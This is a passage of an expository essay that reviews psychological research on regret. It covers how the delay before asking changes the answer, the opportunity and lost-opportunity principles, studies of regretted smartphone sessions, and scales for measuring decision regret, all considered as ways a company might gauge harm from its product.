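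In the later paper, Keinan and Kivetz tested whether this affects what people buy. On a bus to a shopping mall, 57 university staff and students filled in a questionnaire about choosing between an expensive garment they would love and a cheaper one that would do the job. Half predicted which purchase they would regret more the next day, and the other half predicted which they would regret more in ten years. On the way back, those who had thought ten years ahead described 43% of their purchases as things they wanted but didn't need, compared with 26% for the others. Two judges who didn't know the purpose of the study also rated the ten-year group's purchases as more indulgent.

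A second experiment, with 74 students, began three days before Thanksgiving weekend. Those who had imagined looking back on the holiday in 40 years spent an average of $134 on shopping. Those who had imagined looking back the following week spent $93, and those given no date spent $63. The gap between $134 and $93 could be due to chance, but a clearly larger share of the first group's purchases was for pleasure.

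Because the researchers assigned the questions at random, these experiments are better evidence of cause than the comparisons of old and recent regrets. They show that a question about distant regret can make people more indulgent, but not that it makes them better off, since the researchers didn't check years later which shoppers were glad of their purchases. A shop that wants people to spend more has a reason to ask about regret ten years from now, while a savings bank has a reason to ask about regret tomorrow.

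Asking about the past can have a similar effect. In another experiment, students recalled a choice between work and pleasure, then picked a reward of either $5 or some chocolate truffles. Among those who recalled choosing work at least five years earlier, 12 of 18 took the truffles, compared with 8 of 21 among those who recalled choosing work the week before. A company that asks a user to judge how she spent evenings long ago may therefore change how she spends future ones.

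### Two evenings, judged four times

Suppose our viewer spends one Thursday on her feed until midnight. The following Thursday she works until midnight on a presentation and misses a friend's leaving dinner. She might judge the two evenings like this:

| Asked after | The evening on the feed | The evening at work |
|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | "I should be asleep." | "At least it's finished." |
| A day | "I wish I hadn't. I was useless all morning." | "Worth it. They liked the presentation." |
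| A year | "Which evening?" | "I should have gone to the dinner. I've hardly seen her since." |
| Ten years | "I watched too much in those days." | "I can't believe I missed that for work." |

After ten minutes she feels guilt or pride at full strength, but she doesn't yet know how tired she will be or how the presentation will go.

A day later she knows both, so this is the best time to ask about lost sleep. But her guilt over the feed is still fresh, and she doesn't know that she will lose touch with her friend. If the presentation had gone badly, she might still have played it down while the client was deciding. *Investigating the conditional effects of action versus inaction decisions on regret* (2026), which covers nine studies, reports that a good reason for a choice protects people from regret less once a bad result is final than while it could still improve.

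A year later, she can see what the dinner would have meant. She no longer regrets the evening on the feed, but only because the harm was too small to remember, though fifty evenings like it might have added up to a bad year.

Ten years after skipping a dinner to work on a presentation, a user no longer feels guilty about putting play before work, and she can compare the evening with the rest of her life. Keinan and Kivetz suggest that this broader view may improve decisions. But she has also lost much of her sense of what she gained by working. The presentation helped her win a promotion, which she no longer counts because it has become an ordinary part of her life, while she imagines the dinner as more wonderful with each passing year.

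Unlike the cake, the feed probably won't look better years later. Keinan and Kivetz distinguish dilemmas, in which both options are worth having, from lapses, in which people fail to do what they know they should. One of their examples of a lapse is late-night television, because nobody who switches it off feels years later that they missed out. The distinction is plausible, but they didn't test it, and some evenings on a feed are dilemmas. If she had stayed up to watch her brother's band play live from Tokyo, she might feel guilty on Friday but be glad years later.

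A company that asked about both evenings the next day would conclude that work was good for her and the feed was bad. If it asked after ten years, it would hear much more regret about work. Each delay gives some consequences and feelings more weight than others. The company should choose the delay to suit the harm, such as the next afternoon for lost sleep and a year or more for a neglected friendship. It should never rank two products using answers collected after different delays.

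### Asking the same person again

In *The rush of regret*, Summerville asked people to judge the same event several times, which none of the studies of old and recent regrets described so far had done. The participants were women at an American university who had just learned whether a sorority had accepted them. More than a third of women on that campus belong to a sorority, so the result mattered to them. Within three days, 233 women rated their regret about the outcome and about one specific thing that might have gone better. Summerville asked them to rate both again after a week, a month, two months and three months.

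Regret about the overall result fell from 2.9 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale, and regret about the specific event fell from 3.1 to 2.3. Regrets over actions neither started out stronger nor faded faster than regrets over inactions. Summerville suggests that both kinds fade, but that people keep adding new regrets of inaction as they look back. A woman may feel no regret at 20 about not studying a language but start to regret it at 40. On this view, the main change over the years is in which regrets people have, and researchers who ask people for their biggest regrets can't tell new ones from old ones that have lasted.

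Summerville's study also supports the idea that people grow more confident that they could have done otherwise. The women's ratings of their control over the overall result rose from 4.2 to 4.9 in three months, although recruitment was over, so their real control couldn't have changed. Their ratings of control over the specific event showed no such rise. Three months is too short to test what happens over decades. About two-fifths of the women also completed fewer than three of the four later surveys, though those who dropped out had not started with noticeably more or less regret.

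A company could learn things by questioning the same users repeatedly that it couldn't learn by surveying different users each time. Suppose ten users' regret rises from 2 to 6 over a year while ten others' falls from 6 to 2. The average is 4 both times, so surveys of different people would suggest no change. Following the same users would reveal the changes, and asking what they had learned in the meantime would help explain them. A student who stops regretting his late nights after passing his exams has new information. If he stops without learning anything new, his guilt has probably just worn off, and his earlier answer may deserve as much weight as his later one.

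Each question can affect the next answer. Summerville showed the women their own description of the event every time so that they rated the same thing, but this may also have reminded them of a regret they would otherwise have forgotten. Users may also try to be consistent with their earlier answers. A company can check for these effects by giving a random group only the final survey. If that group's answers differ from those of users surveyed all year, the earlier questions probably caused the difference.

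## Whether people regret most where they lost most

The opportunity principle holds that regret is strongest where people still see a chance to put things right. If it is correct, regret can fade just as a harm becomes permanent. A student may stop regretting his late nights because he passes his exams, or because he fails his last attempt and can do nothing more about it.

### Why education came first

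The principle grew out of an attempt to explain what people regret about their lives. In *What We Regret Most . . . and Why*, Roese and Summerville (2005) combined 11 sets of survey data in which 3,041 people reported 4,054 regrets, and sorted the regrets into 12 areas of life. Education accounted for 32.2%, career for 22.3%, romance for 14.8% and parenting for 10.2%. Health and friends accounted for about 1.5% each.

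Education accounts for about a third of the regrets Americans report, but probably not for a third of their losses. Roese and Summerville argue that people regret education so often because they can always go back to it. A 50-year-old who left school at 16 can still enrol at a community college, so the thought that she should have stayed on stays useful and keeps bothering her. Once a chance has gone, people rationalise the loss and the regret subsides. As evidence they cite a computer blackjack experiment by Keith Markman and colleagues, in which players thought more about how they could have done better if they were going to play another round.

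In their own test, 121 students named the area of life where they had the most opportunity to change things and the area where they had the least, then thought of a regret from each and rated its intensity from 1 to 9. Regrets averaged 4.68 in the high-opportunity areas and 4.16 in the low-opportunity ones, a small difference. The students also considered the high-opportunity areas more important. When the researchers controlled for importance, opportunity still predicted regret, but less strongly than importance did. People usually have more to lose in the areas that matter most to them, so some of the students' regret may have depended on the size of the loss.

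In three experiments with 311 students, Roese and Summerville also used persuasive paragraphs or lists of examples to try to make parts of the students' lives seem to offer more or less opportunity. The students' regrets about the past stayed much the same. The researchers conclude that opportunity matters when a bad result arrives, not when people recall it later. A user's regret today may therefore reflect the chances she saw at the time, even if they have since disappeared.

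### When the chance has gone

In 2009 Denise Beike, Figen Karadogan and Keith Markman argued for nearly the opposite. Their lost-opportunity principle holds that people most regret the chances they once had and no longer have. Papé and Martinez (2017) summarise the reasoning in *Past and future regret and missed opportunities*. People who can still act imagine ways to improve matters, which gives them hope and softens their regret, while people who can't act find it hard to put the matter behind them.

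Suppose a woman fails an exam because she watched videos instead of revising. The two principles predict different things about her regret:

| Can she retake it? | Opportunity principle | Lost-opportunity principle |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, every term | Strong, which pushes her to revise | Mild, because she has hope |
| Once more, next week | Strong until the last attempt has passed | Growing as hope runs out |
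| No | Fading as she makes peace with it | Strongest, because she can't put it right |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a chance. Summerville points out that after a break-up, "Could you get back together?" is a different question from "Will you ever date again?" Many people would answer no to the first and yes to the second. Beike and her colleagues were concerned with the first question, and Roese and Summerville with the second.

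In Summerville's study of women hoping to join a sorority, women felt more regret just after the results if they doubted that they could still achieve what they had wanted from membership, such as a better social standing. They also felt more regret over a particular incident if they could no longer correct it. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of confidence that they could correct it went with about a quarter of a point less regret. This supports the lost-opportunity principle. But over the next three months, regret faded more slowly among women who thought their goals were still achievable, as the opportunity principle predicts. Summerville concludes that lost chances make regret stronger at first and open ones make it last longer.

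The evidence that regret lasts longer when a chance remains open is weaker. Women who thought their goals were within reach started with less regret, so it had less room to fall. Summerville's estimates also imply that, for a typical participant, this gap in regret narrowed over the three months but did not close. The study therefore doesn't show that regret ends up stronger where a chance remains open.

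Experiments on chances people are about to miss are no more decisive. Shani, Danziger and Zeelenberg (2015), in *Choosing between options associated with past and future regret*, offered 60 students a mug for five shekels from either of two importers. One had sold it for half that price the week before, and the other would do so the week after. Thirty students bought from the importer whose sale was over and 12 from the one whose sale was coming. More students expected to regret missing the coming sale (31) than the past one (16).

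When Papé and Martinez had 216 students consider one sale at a time, however, the past sale prompted more regret. Once the students had been told about both sales, they leaned towards regretting whichever one they had heard about last. Answers about the price of a mug that change this easily are a poor guide to how people feel about a failed exam.

### Romance and family overtake education

Roese and Summerville's ranking did not hold up in a later national survey. In 2011 Mike Morrison and Neal Roese published the results of telephone interviews with a representative sample of Americans. HealthDay's *When Americans Think of Regrets, Love Tops List* (2011) reports that 370 adults aged 19 to 103 each described one regret in detail. PsyBlog's *The Psychology Of Regrets In Life* (2023) gives the percentages, which differ greatly from the earlier ones:

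| Share of regrets | Combined surveys, 2005 | National survey, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 14.8% | 18.1% |
| Family | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Education | 32.2% | 13.1% |
| Career | 22.3% | 12.2% |
| Finance | 2.5% | 9.9% |

The earlier samples were unusual. Two of them supplied 61% of the people: 1,145 women who had contacted a women's centre at the University of Michigan, and 720 elderly members of a long-running study of gifted people. Some of the women may have been thinking about going back to study, which would have put education on their minds.

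But the earlier samples also contained too many well-educated people, which should have made regrets about education less common. The Kellogg School of Management (2011) reports that in the national survey, people with little education tended to regret their lack of it, while highly educated people had the most regrets about their careers. Roese and Summerville also cite national Gallup polls from 1949, 1953 and 1965 that put education first. The samples are therefore unlikely to explain the whole change.

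How the questions were asked probably mattered too. In five of the earlier data sets, people chose from a list. One of these studies asked them to tick up to three areas they would change if they could live their lives again. Education is a sensible answer to that question because it leads to better jobs and more money. Someone who has to describe a single regret to an interviewer may be more likely to think of a person they lost. Three data sets, including one of those five, covered only things people had failed to do, which leaves out regrets about things they did, such as marrying the wrong person. When Roese and Summerville asked 34 students to write down one vivid regret before showing them any list, romance also came first, although students may have more regrets about romance than older people do.

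Researchers still ask about life regrets in very different ways. *The relationship between life regrets and well-being*, a systematic review, found studies that asked people about their greatest regrets, their unfulfilled goals and the things they wished they had handled differently. How regrets rank therefore depends partly on what each question brings to mind.

How often people mention a regret is also a poor measure of how much it hurts. *Life regrets and the need to belong* (Morrison, Epstude and Roese, 2012) found across five studies that people felt regrets about relationships more intensely than regrets about work or education. The best explanation was that these regrets threatened people's sense of belonging. Towers and colleagues likewise found that regrets about relationships were more intense, although 62% of the New Zealanders in their survey named something else as their greatest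 regret. If losing people we love is among the worst things that can happen to us, the intensity of these regrets does match the size of the loss.

In the national survey, single people were the most likely to have a romantic regret. The opportunity principle could explain this, because single people are free to look for a partner, but so could the idea that regret simply reflects loss, because they don't have one.

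### The person one hoped to be

Regrets also differ in which standard people think they failed to meet. In *The ideal road not taken* (2018), Shai Davidai and Thomas Gilovich distinguish the ideal self, the person someone hopes to become, from the ought self, the person their duties require them to be. Across six studies, people's most enduring regrets came more often from falling short of the ideal self. According to Felix's *Why we struggle to live up to our ideals* (2018), 76% of people said their biggest regret in life was failing to live up to their ideal self.

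Davidai and Gilovich's evidence suggests that this is partly because people deal with failures of duty sooner. Quartz's *A new study on the psychology of persistent regrets can teach you* gives the example of forgetting someone's birthday, which makes people feel guilty and is hard to leave unresolved. People usually feel less pressure to do something about a novel they never wrote.

So the 76% doesn't show that neglected dreams do people more harm than neglected duties. A man who regrets not writing a novel may be imagining a good one, but the one he would have written might have made him miserable and found no readers. He will never find out, and *The One That Got Away* traces some regret to people overestimating options whose results they never see. If he is surveyed years later about the evenings he spent on his phone, he may mention the novel and not the friends he neglected, though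 losing touch with them may have harmed him more.

### The same loss, with and without a second chance

Suppose Maya and Tom each spent an hour every evening for three years watching videos, when they would otherwise have been learning Spanish. Each has lost nearly 1,100 hours of practice. Maya's evenings are still free, so she could join a class next week, but Tom can't because he now works nights and looks after his father.

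The opportunity principle predicts that Maya will regret those years more. If she rates her regret at six out of seven and Tom rates his at three, a company that treated these scores as measures of harm would conclude that its videos had hurt Maya twice as much. But both users lost the same number of hours, and Tom is worse off from now on because Maya can make up some of what she lost. The lost-opportunity principle predicts the reverse, perhaps three for Maya and six for Tom. Those scores are in a more plausible order, but they still make the same three years look twice as harmful for Tom as for Maya.

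The company could ask both of them what they could still do about it, and compare Maya's score only with the scores of people with similar chances. If regret is a tool for learning, her six is still useful, because it suggests that she would welcome help finding a class. Tom may need help too, but the company won't be able to tell from his score.

Comparisons between topics have the same problem. Someone can put her phone down tonight, but she may not be able to leave her job or move away from difficult relatives. Students in Roese and Summerville's experiment most often named career and family as the areas that were hard to change. If people regret evenings on a feed more than days in a tedious job, that may be because the evenings are easier to change.

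Older people also tend to have fewer chances to put things right. Roese and Summerville cite a study by Carsten Wrosch and Jutta Heckhausen in which older people's regrets rarely concerned their own actions. Farquhar (2014), in *Opportunity and the Adaptive Management of Regret Across the Lifespan*, assigned younger and older adults to writing exercises that encouraged them either to undo their worst regrets or to let them go. Over three months, regret became less intense among younger adults who worked on undoing it than among those who tried to let go. Older adults slept better if they tried to let go. So if 70-year-olds report less regret about an app than 20-year-olds, the app may have harmed them just as much, and they may have sensibly stopped dwelling on it.

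### People who never had the choice

Roese and Summerville thought it likely that people in caste societies, where birth determined schooling and work, regretted their education and careers much less than Americans do now. They offered no data on this, but *Choice begets regret*, a forum post its author labels speculative, illustrates the reasoning with a hypothetical subsistence farmer's son, John, who would rather have been a lawyer. Because he could never have become one, his failure to do so doesn't reflect badly on him. John has missed a great deal, but he made no decision he could blame himself for. He still wants the life he couldn't have, so this isn't a case of adaptive preferences, yet he may report no regret in a survey.

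However, some people with few options do report deep regret. In *Life satisfaction, regret, and death reflection among older adults in Turkey*, more than half of the participants traced their deepest regrets to missed opportunities, including lost schooling. Many said family pressure or an early marriage had kept them from continuing their education. Most of them must have lost that chance decades ago, which fits the lost-opportunity principle much better. But the researchers asked about things people wished they had not "done/experienced", so the answers could include sorrow over what others did to them as well as regret over their own choices.

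The difference between regret and loss matters when a company compares richer and poorer users. Suppose a chatbot gives the same bad tax advice to a woman who could have paid an accountant and a man who couldn't, and both are fined the same amount. She may regret relying on the chatbot, while he may report no regret because he had nowhere else to turn, even though the fine takes a larger share of his income.

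## What reports of regretted phone use pick out

Even if regret is a poor guide to the size of a loss, a company might still learn more from it than from the figure it already has, the time each person spent in the app. People interpret that figure in opposite ways. *About Half of U.S. Smartphone Owners Say They Spend Too Much Time* (Heer, 2026) quotes the design professor Ruby Thelot, who takes the growing time people spend on Instagram as a sign that they like it.

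In a Pew Research Center survey from May and June 2026, 53% of American adults said they spent too much time on their smartphone, 36% said the amount was about right, and 3% said they spent too little (Anderson et al., 2026, *About half of Americans say they spend too much time*). Among adults under 30, 70% said "too much", compared with 25% of those aged 65 and over.

Heer suspects that some of this is for show, because criticizing one's own phone use wins approval, though he hears the same complaint from friends. But *Half of Americans say they spend too much time on their smartphone* (2026), a news report on the same survey, reports that 62% of those who say they spend too much time had tried to cut back in the past year, as had 45% of all adults. Of everyone who tried, a quarter thought they had done very or extremely well, while 23% had little or no success.

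Young adults may complain more about their phone use simply because they use their phones more: 42% use them "almost constantly", against 9% of the oldest group. So we can't tell from the survey whether these judgements add anything to a count of minutes. To find out, researchers have to compare sessions of similar length and see whether people regret some more than others.

### Asking about one session at a time

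Lukoff, Yu and colleagues developed an early version of the method in *What Makes Smartphone Use Meaningful or Meaningless?* (2018). For two weeks, an app on the phones of 45 American adults logged 86,402 sessions of app use. For 9,318 of these sessions, it asked the user a few questions at the start, partway through or just after the end. It did this only once per session, because the researchers expected the first interruption to change what the person did next. People found their phone use less meaningful when they had opened an app out of habit, and when they used it for entertainment or to scroll through social media without interacting with anyone.

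People don't necessarily regret phone sessions they find meaningless. Lukoff and colleagues point out that pictures of kittens can cheer someone up and still feel meaningless, and few people would regret spending a minute on them. When Ahmed and colleagues later asked for ratings of both meaningfulness and regret, the correlation was only −0.18.

Cho, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Reflect, not Regret*, asked about regret directly, and about particular features instead of whole apps. They followed 29 Android users of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and the messaging app KakaoTalk for a week, and found three patterns behind regretted use. People checked posts from accounts they followed out of habit and soon ran out of anything rewarding. Recommended posts sidetracked them when shown next to something they had come to use, as on Instagram's search page. And short recommended videos kept them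 watching just a bit more. To decide whether they regretted a session, participants compared what they had got from it with what they could have got by putting the phone down, and a count of minutes measures neither.

### Ninety minutes, planned or unplanned

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether regret is more closely related to how long people spend on social media or to how that time compares with what they intended. After each of the 21 participants closed a social media app, a notification asked them to rate their regret from 1 to 7. It also asked how long they had spent compared with what they had intended, from 1 (much less) to 7 (much more). The participants rated 1,445 sessions in seven days. Half of the sessions lasted less than a minute and a half, but the longest lasted two and a half hours.

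The researchers then fitted models that predict regret from a session's length, from how far it overran, or from both. Minutes and scale points aren't directly comparable, so they converted each into standard deviations, which measure how widely values spread around their average. One standard deviation was about 13 minutes of length, or about 1.4 points on the question about intentions. The table gives the difference in regret, in points on the seven-point scale, associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in each measure.

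| What the model includes | 13 more minutes | 1.4 more points of overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.36 | |
| Overrun only | | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.72 |

The last row shows how regret varies with length among sessions that overran equally, and with overrun among sessions of equal length. If two sessions overran equally but one lasted 13 minutes longer, its predicted regret is only 0.18 of a point higher. So about half of the apparent effect of length arose because long sessions also tended to overrun.

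Suppose our viewer and her neighbour each watch for ninety minutes, but only the neighbour had planned to. A log of minutes would show no difference between the two evenings. The model, which uses both length and overrun, predicts regret of about 6.1 for the viewer and 4.5 for the neighbour, assuming each is otherwise average. These predictions are rough because few sessions lasted anything like that long.

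Overrunning alone accounts for only about 23% of the variation in regret, while session length accounts for about 4%. Stable differences between participants account for about 20%, so most of the variation is between sessions by the same person.

Among sessions of equal length, regret was also 0.30 points higher at night than during the day, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to competition with sleep. But they defined night as midnight to 10 a.m., so it included scrolling in bed after waking up, and our viewer's evening would count as day. They also didn't control for overrunning in this comparison, so people may regret night sessions more simply because they overrun more then.

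The evidence on interrupted work is weaker. Regret was 0.18 of a point higher when people had come straight from a productivity app, but the plausible range ran from −0.09 to 0.42, so there may be no effect. The category also included the camera and photo gallery, so someone who had just been looking at photos counted as coming from work. The interviews are more persuasive. One participant felt the most regret when avoiding a task at work, and the researchers report that people in this position often knew they were avoiding something while they scrolled, so their regret didn't depend on learning the consequences later.

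Ahmed and colleagues tried to predict regret from what the phone had recorded before each session, such as the time of day, earlier screen time and how often the person had switched apps. They counted a session as regretted if its regret rating was above that person's own median. For someone new to the model, it ranked a regretted session above one that wasn't regretted about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the model was trained on some of the person's own ratings, the figure was 73%. A platform also knows what people watched and for how long, so it could probably predict regret better, but it would still have to ask people about their regret to train the model.

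### Messages, feeds and comments

Guo and colleagues used an app that took a screenshot every five seconds during a sample of sessions. The AI model GPT-4o then sorted 34,313 screenshots from Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and Reddit by what the user was doing, such as messaging, searching or viewing recommended posts. In a test, its labels matched those of human judges 79% of the time.

When the 17 participants looked back at the end of the day, they most regretted sessions spent mainly on recommended content or on reading comments. They regretted messaging and searching least, and viewing posts from accounts they followed fell in between. One participant described recommended posts as "random", and another disliked the obnoxious comments under political news. Participants also regretted sessions they started with no specific goal more than sessions they started for any other reason.

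Longer sessions still brought more regret after the researchers accounted for activity and motive, so time spent is some evidence of regret. But a daily total leaves out much of what people object to. On Instagram, participants tended to begin with messages and posts from accounts they followed, then see more and more recommended content after about a minute. Ten one-minute visits may therefore leave someone with less to regret than one ten-minute visit.

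In 90 of the 136 sessions that participants began in order to message someone, they ended up doing something else. Average regret was 3.02 in those 90 sessions, 2.87 in the 46 that consisted only of messaging, and 3.95 in the 181 sessions that people began in order to browse social media. People who set out to browse regretted their sessions more than those who drifted from messaging to something else, which suggests that broken plans are not the only thing people regret.

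The small difference between 3.02 and 2.87 may understate the effect of drifting, because a single screenshot of anything but messaging was enough for a session to count as drift. GPT-4o recognised 15 of the 16 messaging screenshots in the test. If it makes mistakes at that rate, and independently each time, it would wrongly find drift in nearly half of all pure messaging sessions with ten screenshots, and ten screenshots take less than a minute to collect. An advertisement or a notification would also count as drift. Many of the 90 sessions may therefore have involved no real change of plan.

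This problem doesn't affect the high regret over planned browsing, but that regret may come from people browsing for longer than they meant to. Guo and colleagues asked people why they were opening the app, not how long they meant to stay. By their measure, someone who intended to browse for five minutes and browsed for forty did what she set out to do, although she overran badly by the measure Ahmed and colleagues used.

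### What people would rather have done

Participants in these studies compared their sessions with something better they could have been doing. In *I Wish I Had*, Terzimehić and Aragon-Hahner (2022) asked 67 people, about three-quarters of them students, to imagine that they had just spent a certain length of time on their phones and regretted it, and to say what would have been a better use of the time. For sessions of under five minutes, participants answered 29 times that there was nothing to regret, but they never gave that answer for sessions of over half an hour. Mentions of having missed the chance to do something else rose from 0 to 22.

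People usually said a session became regrettable after about ten minutes, though they also regretted shorter sessions that interrupted something or left them feeling bad. One participant put the limit for Instagram at seven minutes, after which catching up became mindless. These were guesses about imagined sessions. Another 18 people did not continue in the study because they said they had never regretted using their phones.

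For sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, participants typically thought it "very likely" that they would have preferred to relax, go outside, look after themselves or do chores. For longer sessions, they typically gave the same rating to every activity on the list except mental exercise, including work and chores as well as time with friends. These answers suggest that people wanted to stop, but they don't show how much people lost by carrying on. When participants suggested their own alternatives, they leaned towards leisure, and many wrote "sleep".

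Even if people had put down their phones, they might also not have done what they would have preferred to do. In the experiments that paid people to leave Facebook or Instagram, participants spent much of the freed time on other apps or television.

People may also overlook the drawbacks of the alternative. Schoetensack, Ogden and colleagues (2026), in *Why we feel regret and guilt about using digital technology*, interviewed 150 people in six European countries about their free time. They didn't ask about regret, so any mention of it was unprompted. A 37-year-old man in the Polish group explained that to play his guitar he had to get it out, wipe it down, fetch the amplifier and connect the cables, whereas his phone was already there. If he regrets his evening the next day, he will probably compare the scrolling with the music and overlook the effort of setting up.

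Many of those interviewed believed they should spend free time productively or on improving themselves. A woman in the Czech group calculated that she could have reached intermediate German if she had spent her Instagram time on a language app. Others discounted their enjoyment because they saw it as part of an addictive habit. Some also mentioned harms they had heard about but not experienced, and Schoetensack and colleagues found tentative signs that hearing about them added to the regret. A 32-year-old British woman said she really enjoyed TikTok at bedtime but had heard talk that it was bad for mental health. She also said it cut into her rest, which she could observe for herself. If a thousand users said the same about their rest, a company would have evidence of lost sleep, whereas a thousand mentions of the mental health talk would mainly show how far it had spread.

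### Is it more than a broken plan?

Part of the gap between 0.76 for overrunning and 0.36 for session length may come from how the researchers measured them. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, participants rated both their regret and how far they had overrun in the same short survey after the session. A bad mood could raise both ratings. Someone who regretted a session might also conclude that she had never meant to stay so long, especially since many people probably have no plan when they check Instagram for ninety seconds. The phone recorded session length, so neither mood nor regret could bias that measurement.

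They could have avoided this by asking people at the start how long they meant to stay. But people who have just said how long they plan to stay are more likely to notice when they stay longer, so asking might cause some of the regret that the answers were meant to help explain.

Even if the link is real, it may be weak evidence about benefit, because a broken plan can cause process regret even when the result is good. Suppose a woman opens Reddit to check one reply and spends an hour reading about moles like the one on her shoulder. She misses her swimming class and rates the session a six for regret. A week later she shows the mole to a doctor, who finds an early melanoma. The hour may have saved her life, but it is already in the survey data as one of her worst sessions. Meanwhile, the student who loses an hour's sleep every night and blames the timetable may have planned all of that phone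 use, so he would have no broken plan to regret.

Phone use that serves as an escape is harder to classify. Some of Lukoff and colleagues' interviewees said that even meaningless use could be worthwhile as a "micro escape" from a bad situation. A participant in the study by Ahmed and colleagues also used social media to escape from problems, but called it a cycle. Watching videos for ten minutes after a row with one's mother might bring relief or put off an apology, and someone could regret it in either case.

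The studies also cover a narrow range of people. Ahmed and colleagues recruited daily social media users, mostly undergraduates at one university, and a single participant supplied about 17% of the sessions. Guo and colleagues' participants were older, but 10 of the 17 had professional or doctoral degrees, and all participants could delete sessions they didn't want the researchers to see. People with essays due or demanding jobs may regret an extra half-hour on their phones that a retired man with a free afternoon might not mind.

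Neither team checked whether the sessions people regretted had left them worse off. Ahmed and colleagues asked participants each evening how restful the previous night's sleep had been, but didn't use the answers to explain regret. The experiments with time limits measured well-being, but didn't compare regretted sessions with others.

Researchers could combine the two approaches by having an app close the feed after half an hour on randomly chosen nights and using a wristband to record how long each user sleeps. Each user's earlier ratings would show which kinds of session she tended to regret. If closing the feed added more sleep on nights when she was watching something she usually regretted than on other nights, her regret would indicate a harm that minutes of use alone had missed. If it added the same amount on both kinds of night, minutes of use would have been just as good a guide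 to lost sleep.

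## How wording and scales change the answer

Researchers who ran such an experiment would still have to decide what to ask about each session, and questions that sound similar can get quite different answers. Meta asks whether a video was worth the viewer's time, while Guo and colleagues asked whether people felt regret.

### What people compare the evening with

Here are five questions someone could ask our viewer about the night she watched videos until midnight, with answers she might give.

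| Question | What she compares the evening with | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do you regret it? | The same evening if she had chosen differently | "Yes, I should have stopped sooner." |
| Was it worth your time? | Other uses of ninety minutes | "Some of it." |
| Would you do it again? | Not watching, on some later night | "Probably. I always do." |
| Are you satisfied? | What she expected from the videos | "Yes, they were funny." |
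| Do you wish it had never been invented? | A world in which nobody has the app | "Yes. We'd all get more sleep." |

"Would you do it again?" is the most ambiguous of the five questions. She took it as a request for a prediction, but someone else might take it to mean "Would you choose it again?" and say no.

A low satisfaction rating may reflect disappointment rather than regret. Marcatto and Ferrante designed their *Regret and disappointment scale* (2008) to tell the two apart.

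The last question could reveal the kind of trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe, which a question about regret might miss.

### Scoring one patient's regret

Researchers can ask several questions and combine the answers. *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* (Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues, 2003) presents the best-known scale of this kind, designed for medical decisions. People rate five statements from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Researchers subtract 1 from each rating and multiply by 25. They reverse the scores for the second and fourth statements, where agreement means more regret, and then average all five. The final score runs from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret).

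Suppose a woman has a knee operation and fills in the scale six months later.

| Statement | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | Agree (2) | 25 |
| I regret the choice that was made | Disagree (4) | 75, reversed to 25 |
| I would make the same choice again | Neither (3) | 50 |
| The choice did me a lot of harm | Disagree (4) | 75, reversed to 25 |
| The decision was a wise one | Agree (2) | 25 |

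Her score is 150 ÷ 5 = 30. The scoring instructions in PhenX Toolkit's *Regret about Healthcare Decisions*, a guide for researchers, omit the reversal and the averaging, so anyone who followed them would give her 250 on a scale with a maximum of 100.

Only the fourth of the five statements is about harm, while the fifth is about how sensibly she decided. The man who drove home drunk and arrived safely might strongly reject the claim that he was harmed but give the most regretful answer to the other four, which would give him a score of 80. A company that wants evidence of harm should therefore look at the fourth answer separately.

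In Brehaut and colleagues' four groups of patients, the scale's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. Alpha measures how closely people's answers to the different statements are related, with a maximum of 1. But *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* reports an alpha of only 0.40. A high alpha also doesn't show that people would give the same answers later. According to *Assessing decision regret in caregivers of deceased German people with cancer*, the original study didn't test this. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020) did in *Psychometric Evaluation of the Chinese Version of the Decision Regret Scale*, and found acceptable stability (0.71).

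Neither kind of reliability shows that regret reflects welfare. Brehaut and colleagues found that people who reported more regret rated their quality of life lower, but the correlation was only about −0.25. One medical decision is a small part of most lives, so a stronger correlation would be surprising.

Most people's regret scores are near zero. Becerra-Perez, Menear and colleagues (2016), in *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, analysed answers that 258 Canadian patients gave two weeks after seeing a family doctor. The average score was 11.7, but the median was 5, and 43% scored zero. *Extent and Predictors of Decision Regret about Health Care Decisions*, a review by some of the same researchers, found an average of 16.5 across 59 studies. If nearly half of a product's users already score zero, an improvement that helps them can't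 lower their scores.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a high score. Becerra-Perez and colleagues call 5 to 25 "mild" regret and 30 or more "moderate to strong". *People Living with Chronic Pain Experience a High Prevalence of Decision Regret* treats any score above zero as regret and any score above 25 as an important level of it. Of the Canadian patients, 57% scored above zero and 12% scored above 25. The woman with the new knee thinks she decided rightly and wisely and says she has no regret, but her single answer of "neither agree nor disagree" puts her score above 25 too.

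PhenX Toolkit advises using the Decision Regret Scale for one distinct decision, not for a continuing process such as a treatment plan. A company could therefore use it to ask a user about taking a chatbot's advice on a job, but it would be a poor fit for a year of evenings spent on a feed. The Ottawa Hospital Research Institute, on its *Decision Regret Scale* page, also forbids changing the statements except to name the decision.

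### Feeling guilty and judging that one chose badly

A woman who spends a free, rainy Sunday watching cookery videos may feel guilty without believing she would have been better off doing something else. *The Regret Elements Scale* (Buchanan, Summerville and colleagues, 2016) measures the feeling and the judgement separately. Five of its statements are about feeling, such as "I feel guilty" and "I feel like kicking myself", and five are about judgement, such as "I should have decided differently" and "I would have been better off had I decided differently".

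One study asked 180 students to describe something they regretted and then rate statements about it. Students who felt worse also tended to judge their choice more harshly (a correlation of 0.67), but a model that treated feeling and judgement as two kinds of regret fitted the answers much better than a model with only one kind. The feeling score was weakly correlated with general distress (0.17) and the judgement score was not clearly correlated with it (0.07), but the difference between those correlations could be due to chance.

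For a company, a user's judgement that they would have been better off otherwise is the more useful of the two, because it is a direct claim about harm. The user still has to guess what would have happened otherwise, but their answer would at least distinguish the cookery viewer from the man who slept through his interview, which a single question about regret might not do.

### Leading questions and one-sided scales

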